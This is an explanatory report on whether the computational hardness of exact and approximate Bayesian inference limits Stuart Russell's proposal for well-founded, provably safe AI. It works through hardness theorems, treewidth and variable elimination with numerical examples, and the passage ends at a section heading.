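# Is Bayesian inference too hard to compute for well-founded AI to work at scale?

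## What well-founded AI is and why it depends on Bayesian inference

Well-founded AI is an approach to AI in which engineers build a system from parts that each have a stated meaning, then work out how the whole will behave from what the parts mean and how they fit together. The term comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In the version discussed here, the system's knowledge is a probabilistic model, which formally describes how unseen causes produce what a machine can observe. The machine has to reason backwards from its observations to their causes, and the mathematics for doing so is Bayesian inference. For large models this calculation can take longer than anyone could wait, so it is unclear whether such systems could ever match the breadth of today's large neural networks.

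### Russell's proposal

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of four lines of research into AI that is safe by design: well-founded AI, methods that learn human preferences, systems confined to provably sound reasoning, and the formal verification of software. Well-founded systems, as he defined them, build on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate" and allow "the derivation of overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures". In other words, each piece of the system's knowledge refers to something in the world, and a fixed rule gives the meaning of any combination of pieces. Russell explained the term more plainly in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme, saying that people can understand rigorously how the system works, what it knows, what it wants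 and what it will do.

Deep learning, by contrast, trains a neural network from end to end by making enormous numbers of small adjustments to its parameters. Russell told the senators that for most of its history, AI resembled aeronautics or nuclear engineering. Designers broke intelligence into parts, understood each part mathematically, and could usually predict whether a change would help. Deep networks perform well without this kind of design or predictability. Engineers can inspect every number inside one and still not know how it reaches its answers. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wants regulators to require developers to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before they release it. The developer of a black box has little evidence to offer except tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

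Well-founded AI can still use neural networks. Russell describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a traditional game-playing system that searches a tree of moves and uses neural networks for two of its components. People also don't have to write all of a well-founded system's knowledge by hand. Russell (2022) pointed out in *If We Succeed* that science is a modular body of knowledge with well-defined meanings, and that people learned it from data. He also predicted that within a decade the field would move back from end-to-end deep learning towards such representations, with networks handling raw perception, but nearly halfway through that decade this has not happened.

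Russell's *Safe AI*, a set of slides for a talk on cybersecurity, uses the probabilistic programming language as its example of a semantic substrate. A probabilistic program is a model written as a computer program that makes random choices. The slides include a six-statement program for detecting Sybil attacks, in which a dishonest person runs many fake accounts. One statement puts the number of people at around a thousand, give or take a factor of ten. Another gives every honest person exactly one login and every dishonest person around a hundred. A third sets the probability that two logins recommend each other at 0.99 if they have the same owner and have done business. A security analyst can read each line, dispute it and change it without rewriting the rest. But the analyst wants to know which logins share an owner, and that has to be computed from the program and the records of who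 dealt with whom.

### Bayes' rule and a wet lawn

Russell's 2015 review article, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, defines a probability model as an assignment of a probability to every possible world, where a world settles everything the model leaves uncertain. The probabilities add up to one, and the probability of any statement is the total for the worlds in which it is true. Bayesian inference needs four more terms:

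- The *prior* is the probability of the unseen causes before any evidence comes in.
- The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the causes took some particular setting.
- The *posterior* is the probability of the causes once the evidence is taken into account.
- *Marginalisation* means adding up over every possible value of the things one does not know and is not asking about.

Bayes' rule connects them:

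P(causes | evidence) = P(evidence | causes) × P(causes) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction, likelihood times prior, is usually easy to compute, since a program that describes how causes produce evidence supplies both numbers. The bottom is a marginalisation, the sum of that product over every setting of the causes.

In a simple example, rain falls on a lawn with probability 0.2, a sprinkler runs with probability 0.3 independently of the rain, and the grass is wet if either occurs. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of rain or no rain and sprinkler on or off.

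| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | wet |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | wet |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | wet |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | dry |

The grass is wet in three of the worlds, so P(wet) = 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.44. It rains in two of those three, which together have probability 0.2. So P(rain | wet) = 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45, which is more than double the prior probability of rain.

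The same procedure applies to any probabilistic program that makes a finite number of choices. One lists the possible runs, throws out those that contradict the evidence, and adds up the rest. Russell's article suggests the example of a program that rolls three dice, where the task is to find the probability that the second die is even, given a total of 13. Of the 216 possible runs, 21 give a total of 13, and in 12 of those the second die is even, so the answer is 12/21, or about 0.57.

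The lawn example also shows why the calculation can't simply be done one cause at a time. Rain and sprinkler start out independent, but they become dependent once somebody has seen wet grass. If the sprinkler then turns out to have been on, the probability of rain falls from 0.45 back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Working out each cause separately and multiplying the results would put the probability of both at 0.45 × 0.68, or about 0.31. The correct figure is 0.06/0.44, or about 0.14. In a large model, one observation can make a great many causes dependent on each other.

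### From four worlds to a trillion

With 40 yes-or-no causes instead of two, the plain sum has 2^40 terms, or about a trillion. A computer that handled a billion terms a second would finish in about 18 minutes, but with 80 causes it would need about 38 million years.

Sometimes the structure of a problem allows a shortcut. If the 40 causes are independent and any one of them is enough to wet the grass, the lawn stays dry only when all 40 fail to occur, so P(wet) is one minus the product of 40 numbers. (For two causes, 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, as before.) This takes a few dozen multiplications instead of a trillion additions. But the shortcut depends on that arrangement of causes and that piece of evidence. With many lawns, each affected by a different but overlapping set of causes, nobody has a formula that stays short in every case, and the hardness theorems give strong reason to think that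 none exists.

Small programs can describe very large sets of worlds. One model in Russell's article, written in a few lines, describes burglar alarms that earthquakes can also set off. It allows one to three geological regions, with up to four houses in each. Each region either has an earthquake or doesn't. Each house may or may not have a burglary, and its alarm may or may not sound, which makes four combinations per house. One region can therefore turn out in 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 ways. The whole model has 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 possible worlds, the figure Russell gives.

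Russell has been open about the difficulty of Bayesian inference. *If We Succeed* says that probabilistic programming languages are attractive because they can express any probability model and come with general-purpose inference algorithms, so that "in principle, at least" a new subject needs no new mathematics. That qualification matters for a system that monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests. The same essay says the system began as a model that took a few minutes to write, but the 2015 article reports that the working version relies on an inference algorithm made specially for it. That article calls exact inference usually infeasible for models of this kind and generic inference "too slow".

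A letter in Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published the article, disputed this verdict, saying that researchers in statistical relational learning, a neighbouring field, had already developed many efficient algorithms for such models. Both claims can be true, because an algorithm may be fast on the models people have tried it on and too slow to be useful on others. A general-purpose AI can't choose which questions it will have to answer, so it may need the models on which the algorithm is slow.

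### Three ways to be wrong

A machine that reasons with a probabilistic model can fail because its model is wrong, because it draws wrong inferences from a correct one, or because it pursues the wrong objective.

If the sprinkler really runs with probability 0.6, twice what the model assumes, then the model is wrong, and the machine reports 0.45 for rain when the correct answer is about 0.29, even though its arithmetic is flawless. If every number in the model is right, but the machine lacks the time for the full sum, takes a shortcut and reports 0.9, then the inference is wrong. The machine could also compute 0.45 correctly but, when told to keep the grass dry, pave over the lawn. Russell calls this last kind of failure the King Midas problem, after the king who got precisely what he asked for. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian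 report of an interview from that October, Russell now thinks a machine that knows exactly what people want is an unattainable goal.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell (2024), proposes an architecture that helps to keep these failures separate. It combines a world model, a safety specification that sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved within it for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. Inference error is harder to quantify in this way, because that requires knowing how far the computed answer is from an exact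 answer that is too hard to compute.

The rest of this report is about wrong inference, the failure that intractability bears on directly. Perfect inference would not fix a bad model, but inference can affect whether a machine has the right objective. Russell's remedy for the Midas problem is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. The machine starts with a prior over human preferences and updates it by watching what people do, which is Bayesian inference. A machine that does this update badly may end up with the wrong objective even if its designers did everything else correctly.

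### The dilemma

Suppose an auditor has proved that a machine will never take an action if its model puts the chance of injuring someone above one per cent. The proof concerns the exact posterior, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives when computed in full, but the machine acts on an approximation. If the exact probability is five per cent and the approximation is half of one per cent, the machine will take the action. The program contains no mistake and the proof is still valid, but it applies only to a machine with unlimited time to compute.

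Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian learning of a world model is typically intractable, and they suggest approximating it with neural networks or sampling. They argue that both should approach the true posterior as computing power grows. That may not be enough by the standard of their own scale for verifiers, which places guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite computation at level 6 out of 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a verifier must bound what it has missed after a finite run. It seems fair to hold inference to the same standard, since a machine that has to act now can use only the approximation it has computed so far.

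Making inference faster can also make it harder to inspect. The fastest approximations tend to come from neural networks, which are trained in advance and then return an answer almost at once. But these networks are the kind of opaque system that well-founded AI was supposed to replace, and the machine would rely on them to form its beliefs. An auditor could read every line of the probabilistic model and still not know why the machine assigns a high probability to rain. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, lists formally proving that a probabilistic program's inferences "were correctly performed on specified data" among its challenge problems for other researchers.

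There are five main responses to this problem. The most pessimistic is that if even approximate inference is hard in general, no method can guarantee reliable answers for every model, so the assurance cannot extend to general-purpose AI. A second is to use only models for which exact inference is tractable, which limits what the models can express. A third keeps the models general and relies on sampling or optimisation, which work with any model and tend to improve with more computing power. Supporters of a fourth, amortized inference, include Yoshua Bengio with the proposed Scientist AI. They would train a neural network once to return approximate posteriors for whatever evidence arrives. The fifth is to have a network propose answers and use the model to weigh or reject them. This relies on the idea, which *AI and World Models* (2026) states explicitly, that a Bayesian inference is easier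 to verify than to create.

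## The case that the barrier is real: exact and approximate inference are both provably hard

For the lawn with 40 causes, a product of 40 numbers replaced a trillion additions. Theorems from the 1990s give strong reason to think that many probabilistic models have no such shortcut, even if a rough answer is enough. They show that anyone who could do Bayesian inference quickly on every model could also quickly solve a huge family of other problems, for which computer scientists have looked for fast solutions for half a century without success.

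### NP-hard and #P-hard problems

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes one member of this family in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed list almost instantly, because it needs only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

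A method takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than n^k, where n is the size of the problem and k is a fixed number. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one in polynomial time. The usual starting point is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for any setting of those variables.

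The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions rather than finding one. A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting the solutions also shows whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are NP-hard too.

Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. The formula "(a or b) and (b or c)" contains no "not", so setting every variable to true satisfies it, and the same is true of any formula without a "not". Counting the solutions requires splitting them into cases. If b is true, a and c can be anything, which gives four solutions. If b is false, a and c must both be true, which gives one more, so 5 of the 8 settings work. With hundreds of overlapping pairs, the cases multiply, and no known method is always fast.

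### Exact inference as counting

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model drawn as a diagram. Arrows run to each variable from its direct causes, and a table gives the variable's probability for every combination of those causes' values. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the result holds because such a network can encode any satisfiability problem.

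The encoding sets each of the n variables in a formula φ by a fair coin flip, and the inference problem is to compute the probability that φ is true. Each setting of the variables has probability 1/2^n, so if φ has s solutions, the answer is s/2^n. For the small formula above, it is 5/8. An answer greater than zero means that φ is satisfiable. Multiplying the answer by 2^n gives the number of solutions, which makes exact inference #P-hard too, as Chavez and Cooper (1990) noted in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*.

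This model needs one line for each coin and one for each "and", "or" or "not", and an auditor could read and check every line. But the readability that draws Russell to probabilistic programs doesn't make their posteriors easier to compute.

Counting solutions is intractable even for some simple formulas that a sensible model could contain. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved this for monotone formulas, which contain no "not", and for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if a and b, then c" and are common in expert systems. A computer can quickly find a solution to either kind if one exists, but Roth showed that even approximate counting is intractable.

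### Why a rough answer can be just as hard

An estimate has *absolute error* ε if it lies within ε of the true probability p. It has *relative error* ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). If p is 0.001, an estimate with absolute error 0.01 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.011, while one with relative error 0.1 must be between about 0.0009 and 0.0011.

When there is no evidence to condition on, estimating an event's probability to within a small absolute error takes little computation. One runs the probabilistic program many times and records how often the event happens. About 18,500 runs are enough to come within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many variables the model has. With evidence, only the runs that agree with it count, and there may be almost none of those.

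A short construction shows how much harder the problem becomes. We flip a fair coin for each of the n variables of φ, as before. We then flip another fair coin, and A is the event that it lands heads. Finally, we flip 2n more coins. The evidence E holds if A occurs and φ is true, or if A does not occur and the last 2n coins all land heads. Given E, the machine must estimate the probability of A.

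For a formula with three variables, there are six further coins, and the probability that all six land heads is 1/64.

| | φ has no solution | φ has one solution |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and E) | 0 | 1/2 × 1/8 = 8/128 |
| P(not A and E) | 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128 | 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128 |
| P(A given E) | 0 | 8/9 |

In general, P(A and E) is half of s/2^n, and P(not A and E) is half of 1/2^(2n). Dividing the former by the sum of the two gives

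P(A | E) = s / (s + 2^-n)

This posterior is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/(1 + 2^-n) if it has any, which is at least 8/9 for three or more variables. An algorithm whose absolute error is always under 0.4 must then return less than 0.4 when φ has no solution and more than 0.48 when it has at least one, so its output decides whether φ is satisfiable. A single solution among 2^n settings has a tiny prior probability, but the evidence rules out everything except that solution and an even less likely run of heads, so the solution gets nearly all of the posterior probability.

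Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard for both absolute and relative error. According to Huggins, they also showed that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can achieve either kind of approximation with high probability unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists do not expect. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* states that guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 on every model is NP-hard. The result cannot be extended to larger errors, because an algorithm that always answers 0.5, whatever the evidence, is never off by more than 0.5.

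The auditor in the previous section proved that a machine would never act if its model put the chance of injury above one per cent. Suppose A is the event that somebody gets hurt. The exact posterior is either zero or close to one, and finding out which requires solving the formula, even for a rough estimate.

Simulation fails on this example. If φ has 40 variables and one solution, the evidence holds in about one run in two trillion, so a program that keeps only the runs consistent with the evidence will usually have none to count. The number of runs needed is also hard to work out beforehand. Dagum and Chavez (1993) pointed out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that this number is finite only if the probability in question is above zero, and that deciding whether it is above zero is itself NP-hard.

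One kind of approximation still makes inference easier, reducing its difficulty from that of counting solutions to roughly that of finding one. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) compared several ways of relaxing the demand for an exact answer and found that most leave the problem as hard as before. The exception is an estimate with bounded relative error that is correct with high probability. Computing it becomes feasible for a machine with an *NP oracle*, a hypothetical component that answers any question in NP in one step, while exact counting appears infeasible even with that component. In practice, a program that solves satisfiability problems can replace the oracle. These programs are often fast, but they are not guaranteed to be.

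### The argument from cognitive science

Researchers who model human thought as Bayesian inference ran into the same barrier, since a brain doesn't have time for trillion-term sums either. They usually answered that the brain approximates. In a journal letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) objected that approximation alone cannot guarantee tractability.

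Their example is the most probable explanation, the most likely setting of all the unseen causes. For the wet lawn it is "sprinkler on, no rain", with probability 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55. The letter cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find this setting, one whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability reaches any chosen level between 0 and 1. The auditor's rule needs the posterior probability of a single event such as rain, which these proofs do not cover but Dagum and Luby's theorem does.

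In their letter, Kwisthout and colleagues also explain why so many people believe that approximation works. Modellers see an algorithm quickly give good answers on some of the inputs that the model allows, and assume that it will do so on all of them. Any tractability comes from the restricted inputs, so a modeller who claims tractability should identify the restriction and prove that it is sufficient. One such restriction limits how densely the variables connect.

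This objection applies with some force to the approximations that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Without a description of the models on which they converge quickly, an engineer cannot tell whether a given machine has run long enough. Such descriptions were still scarce five years after the letter. Kwisthout (2016) wrote in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that much less was known about the conditions that make approximate inference tractable than about those for exact inference, which were well known.

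### Posteriors that no program can compute

The inference problems discussed so far can all be solved given enough time, but for some models no amount of time is enough. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed two random quantities between 0 and 1 that a program can generate together to any accuracy, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the value of the other. They encoded the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, in the conditional distribution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. An algorithm for the conditional distribution would answer it, so no such algorithm exists. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

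The difficulty comes from observing a real number exactly. A computer has to answer after reading only finitely many digits, so the digits it has not read must make only a small difference to the answer. Some conditional distributions change too abruptly for this. Ackerman and colleagues begin with a model that behaves one way at rational numbers and another way at irrational ones, which lie arbitrarily close together. They then show that continuity does not guarantee computability, by constructing an example whose conditional distribution varies continuously with the observation but is still uncomputable.

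This result matters less for AI than it might seem. The same paper proves that posteriors are computable, under mild conditions, when the observations are discrete, when the model supplies a suitable probability density, or when the measurement includes independent noise with a smooth enough distribution. Real instruments are noisy and report a limited number of digits. The theorem does rule out a universal inference engine for probabilistic programming languages that accepts any program and any observation, so the designer of a well-founded AI has to exclude some programs from the start, even with unlimited computing time.

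### What is still unproved

The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby are conditional, because they show that inference is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody has proved that any problem in NP is hard. If P equalled NP, satisfiability would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the result of Chakraborty and colleagues implies that approximate inference with bounded relative error would have a randomised one. Exact inference might still be intractable, because it involves counting.

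P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability at 96 per cent and thought a proof might come at any time because AI systems were settling old problems so quickly. Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect one soon. A proof that the classes differ would remove the main caveat from the hardness theorems, but it would change little for engineers, who have no fast general algorithm either way.

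Aaronson's figure was 97 per cent until a Claude model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Complexity theorists had long used this hypothesis, which implies that the hardest satisfiability problems with n variables need time that grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the model's algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three variables. The algorithm decides whether there are any solutions and counts them, in time whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

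Since exact inference is a form of counting, this means we can no longer safely say that its worst cases take exponential time. They may still take longer than any polynomial. A running time of 2^(n/log n), for instance, is less than exponential but still impractically long for large n. Judging by a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced at about the same time, this has had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

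### The permanent and the proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns a sum that arises in Bayesian inference.

Suppose a radar shows two blips, one from aircraft 1 and one from aircraft 2, and the machine has to work out which is which. Aircraft 1 fits the left blip with likelihood 0.9 and the right blip with 0.2. Aircraft 2 fits the left blip with 0.3 and the right with 0.6. Of the two possible matchings, aircraft 1 on the left and aircraft 2 on the right has likelihood 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the reverse has likelihood 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If both matchings were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the first is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9.

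The sum at the bottom of that fraction is the *permanent* of the table of likelihoods. For n aircraft and n blips, the permanent adds up one product for every possible matching, and twenty aircraft have about 2.4 billion billion matchings. Dividing by the permanent turns scores into probabilities, as dividing by P(evidence) does in Bayes' rule. Matching logins to people or seismic signals to explosions involves similar sums, usually with further complications.

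The permanent resembles the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra that adds half of the same products and subtracts the rest. The minus signs allow cancellations that let computers calculate determinants quickly. No such shortcut is known for the permanent. Valiant proved that computing it is #P-complete, meaning that it is in #P and as hard as any problem in that class, even when every entry in the table is 0 or 1.

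Valiant's conjecture is about algebraic circuits, which are fixed series of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of formulas that such circuits can compute in a polynomial number of steps, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many terms of that kind, including the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3.

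This result supports the pessimist and does not depend on whether P equals NP. For at least one natural family of models, no polynomial number of additions and multiplications yields the exact normalising sum. The permanent therefore has no shortcut like the one for the lawn that uses only arithmetic.

But the bound grows very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, a thousand aircraft would require at least three million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The best known method needs about 2^n steps, as Aaronson notes, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between the two. The theorem also covers only algebraic circuits, which must give a formula that is correct for every input. An ordinary program can read the digits of its input, branch, and use facts about those particular numbers. Nobody has proved that such a program can't compute the permanent in polynomial time,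 and Quanta Magazine describes the result's bearing on P versus NP as an open question.

Most importantly, the theorem is about exact computation. In the early 2000s, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries, to any chosen relative accuracy, in polynomial time. Likelihoods are never negative, so approximate inference is feasible in the radar problem even though exact inference is hard. The proofs of November 2026 therefore add considerable support to Cooper's result on exact inference but none to Dagum and Luby's on approximate inference.

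### What the pessimist can conclude

The hardness theorems apply to well-founded AI because they concern methods that must work in every case, as its guarantee requires. If P ≠ NP, any inference engine that accepts all models and always finishes in polynomial time will give a badly wrong answer or no answer on some inputs. The auditor's proof does not cover these inputs, and designers can't patch them one at a time because there are infinitely many. More computing power helps only a little. If the work doubles with each added variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more variables.

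The usual reply is that these results describe the worst case. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) write in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that NP-hardness means "no more, no less" than that we can't hope for a polynomial-time algorithm that solves all instances. NP-hardness implies nothing about how common the hard instances are. Poole and Mackworth also state the hardness results, then note that real problems often have structure that an algorithm can exploit.

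Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Dagum and Luby themselves. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), they observed that the hardness of approximation relies on extreme probabilities, arbitrarily close to zero. In the construction with φ, for example, the coin flips determine whether the formula is true, so its probability given the flips is always 0 or 1. They gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins states the condition in terms of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that each value of each variable can have across all settings of its direct causes. The algorithm applies if the largest of these ratios stays below some polynomial in the size of the network. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard, and that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really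 random.

That conclusion is too optimistic for a machine that makes many observations. Suppose that φ is a list of clauses joined by "and", and that every clause has 2n sensors, each of which reads positive with probability 2/3 if the clause is true and 1/3 if it is false. No probability here is extreme, and every ratio is at most 2. If all the sensors read positive, a setting that satisfies every clause is at least 2^(2n) times as likely as one that breaks a clause. At most 2^n settings break a clause, so if φ has a solution, the solutions together have at least 1/(1 + 2^-n) of the posterior probability, the same figure as before. A method that drew reliable samples from this posterior would find a solution almost at once. Many weak observations can therefore make inference as hard as a few decisive ones can, and Dagum and Luby's algorithm can offer a general guarantee only when observations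 are few.

Hard cases are not always contrived. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, like the scrambling that a website applies to passwords before storing them. Ackerman and colleagues mention that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is difficult to sample from the posterior for a random string given its scrambled version. This is true for typical strings, and anyone can produce as many examples as they like. An adversary who controls some of what a machine observes could exploit these examples.

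Still, the password example suggests why the pessimist's conclusion may be less damaging in practice. Given the scrambled version of a strong password, the exact posterior is close to certain about what the password is. A machine that still treats every password as possible has made an enormous inference error, yet no one would think it unsafe. A machine is dangerous when it is confidently wrong about something that matters to its next action. Declining to act whenever it can't bound its error would avoid this danger but make the machine less useful, and the hardness theorems don't determine how much less.

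The theorems apply equally to the opaque systems that Russell wants to replace, although the developers of those systems, unlike proponents of well-founded AI, do not usually promise a proof. A large neural network that always estimated P(A | E) to within 0.4 would solve satisfiability, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time training method can produce such a network of feasible size and speed.

In 1990 Cooper advised researchers to stop searching for a general, efficient inference algorithm and to work on special cases, average cases and approximations. Three years later Dagum and Luby showed that approximate inference is also hard in general, so the natural place to look for a guarantee of efficiency is in the choice of models.

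## The case for restricting the models so that exact inference stays feasible

The hardness theorems apply to inference engines that must accept every model, so they do not rule out fast exact inference in an engine that accepts only models with a suitably simple structure. For some structures, exact inference takes a fraction of a second even with thousands of variables. A designer who uses only such models eliminates inference error, apart from rounding. The auditor's proof then applies to the beliefs the machine acts on.

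If the models are restricted, the real pattern of causes may not fit any permitted structure, and the machine will then compute exact answers from a wrong model. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, defends accepting this risk in return for exact inference. Peharz argues that most research on probabilistic models pursues expressive power and leaves inference to approximations, partly because researchers assume that tractable models must perform worse. But an approximation in the middle of a long calculation can make the final answer arbitrarily bad. A model that is too simple also gives bad answers, but exact inference at least lets the designer compute the probability the model assigns to new data and compare it with a rival model's.

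### Eliminating variables one at a time

Suppose it rains on Monday with probability 0.2. On each later day it rains with probability 0.8 if it rained the day before and 0.1 if it didn't. It rained on Thursday, and we want the probability that it rained on Monday.

Listing every world would mean adding eight products, one for each combination of rain and no rain on the first three days. *Variable elimination* removes the unwanted days one by one and stores each result in a small table.

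1. Eliminate Wednesday. If Tuesday was wet, the probability of rain on Thursday is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. If Tuesday was dry, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.
2. Eliminate Tuesday. If Monday was wet, the probability of rain on Thursday is 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.562. If Monday was dry, it is 0.1 × 0.66 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.219.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to Monday. The two products are 0.2 × 0.562 = 0.1124 and 0.8 × 0.219 = 0.1752, so the posterior probability of rain on Monday is 0.1124/0.2876, or about 0.39.

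The second step saves work by reusing the two numbers from the first step instead of recalculating Wednesday for every combination of Monday and Tuesday. This hardly matters with four days, but with 100 days, elimination needs about 400 multiplications, while the full list has 2^99 worlds, or about 6 × 10^29.

### Treewidth

The same procedure works on any Bayesian network. To eliminate a variable, the machine multiplies together all the tables that mention it and sums the product over that variable's values. The resulting table covers every other variable that appeared in those tables, so tables can grow as the machine eliminates more variables.

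How much the tables grow depends on the order in which variables are eliminated. If one disease causes 40 symptoms independently, eliminating the symptoms first never involves more than two variables at a time, whereas eliminating the disease first creates a table over all 40 symptoms, with about a trillion entries. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but simple rules often do well, such as always eliminating the variable that leaves the smallest table.

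A model's *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that elimination must handle together under the best possible order. With n variables, d possible values for each and treewidth w, the work is roughly proportional to n × d^(w+1), so it grows linearly with the number of variables and exponentially with the treewidth.

A chain has treewidth 1 whatever its length. In a square grid, where each variable depends directly on the one above it and the one to its left, elimination has to keep track of a row's worth of variables at once as it moves across the grid, so a k-by-k grid has treewidth k.

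| Model | Treewidth | Largest table, two values per variable | Largest table, ten values per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 100 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 10 | 2,048 | 100 billion |
| Chain of 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 100-by-100 grid | 100 | about 2.5 × 10^30 | 10^101 |

Exact inference on the 10-by-10 grid of yes-or-no variables takes roughly 200,000 operations, which is still easy for a laptop. The same grid with ten values per variable would strain a large computer, and the 100-by-100 grid is infeasible with either kind of variable.

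*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) describes a guideline that engineers use to keep treewidth low by limiting the number of direct causes of each variable. The guideline does not guarantee low treewidth, because the grid's treewidth grows with its size even though no variable in it has more than two direct causes.

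Their main purpose was to prove that low treewidth is close to necessary for efficient inference, as well as sufficient. They showed that any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks must take time exponential in the treewidth, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, described in the previous section, contradicts that hypothesis, so the theorem can't settle the matter.

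The proof turns a constraint-satisfaction problem, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, into a Bayesian network whose treewidth is at most three higher than the problem's. A fast inference method for all networks of high treewidth would therefore also give a fast method for all timetabling problems of high treewidth, and nobody has found one.

Kwisthout and colleagues also stressed that particular families of networks might have other features that an algorithm could exploit. In the example of the lawn with 40 causes, the table for wet grass includes all 40, which gives the model a treewidth of 40, but the answer can still be computed by multiplying 40 numbers. A designer can also rewrite the model so that each "or" takes only two inputs and passes its result to the next, which reduces the treewidth to 2. Low treewidth is therefore a useful test, but inference isn't necessarily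 slow in a model that fails it.

### Models without extreme probabilities

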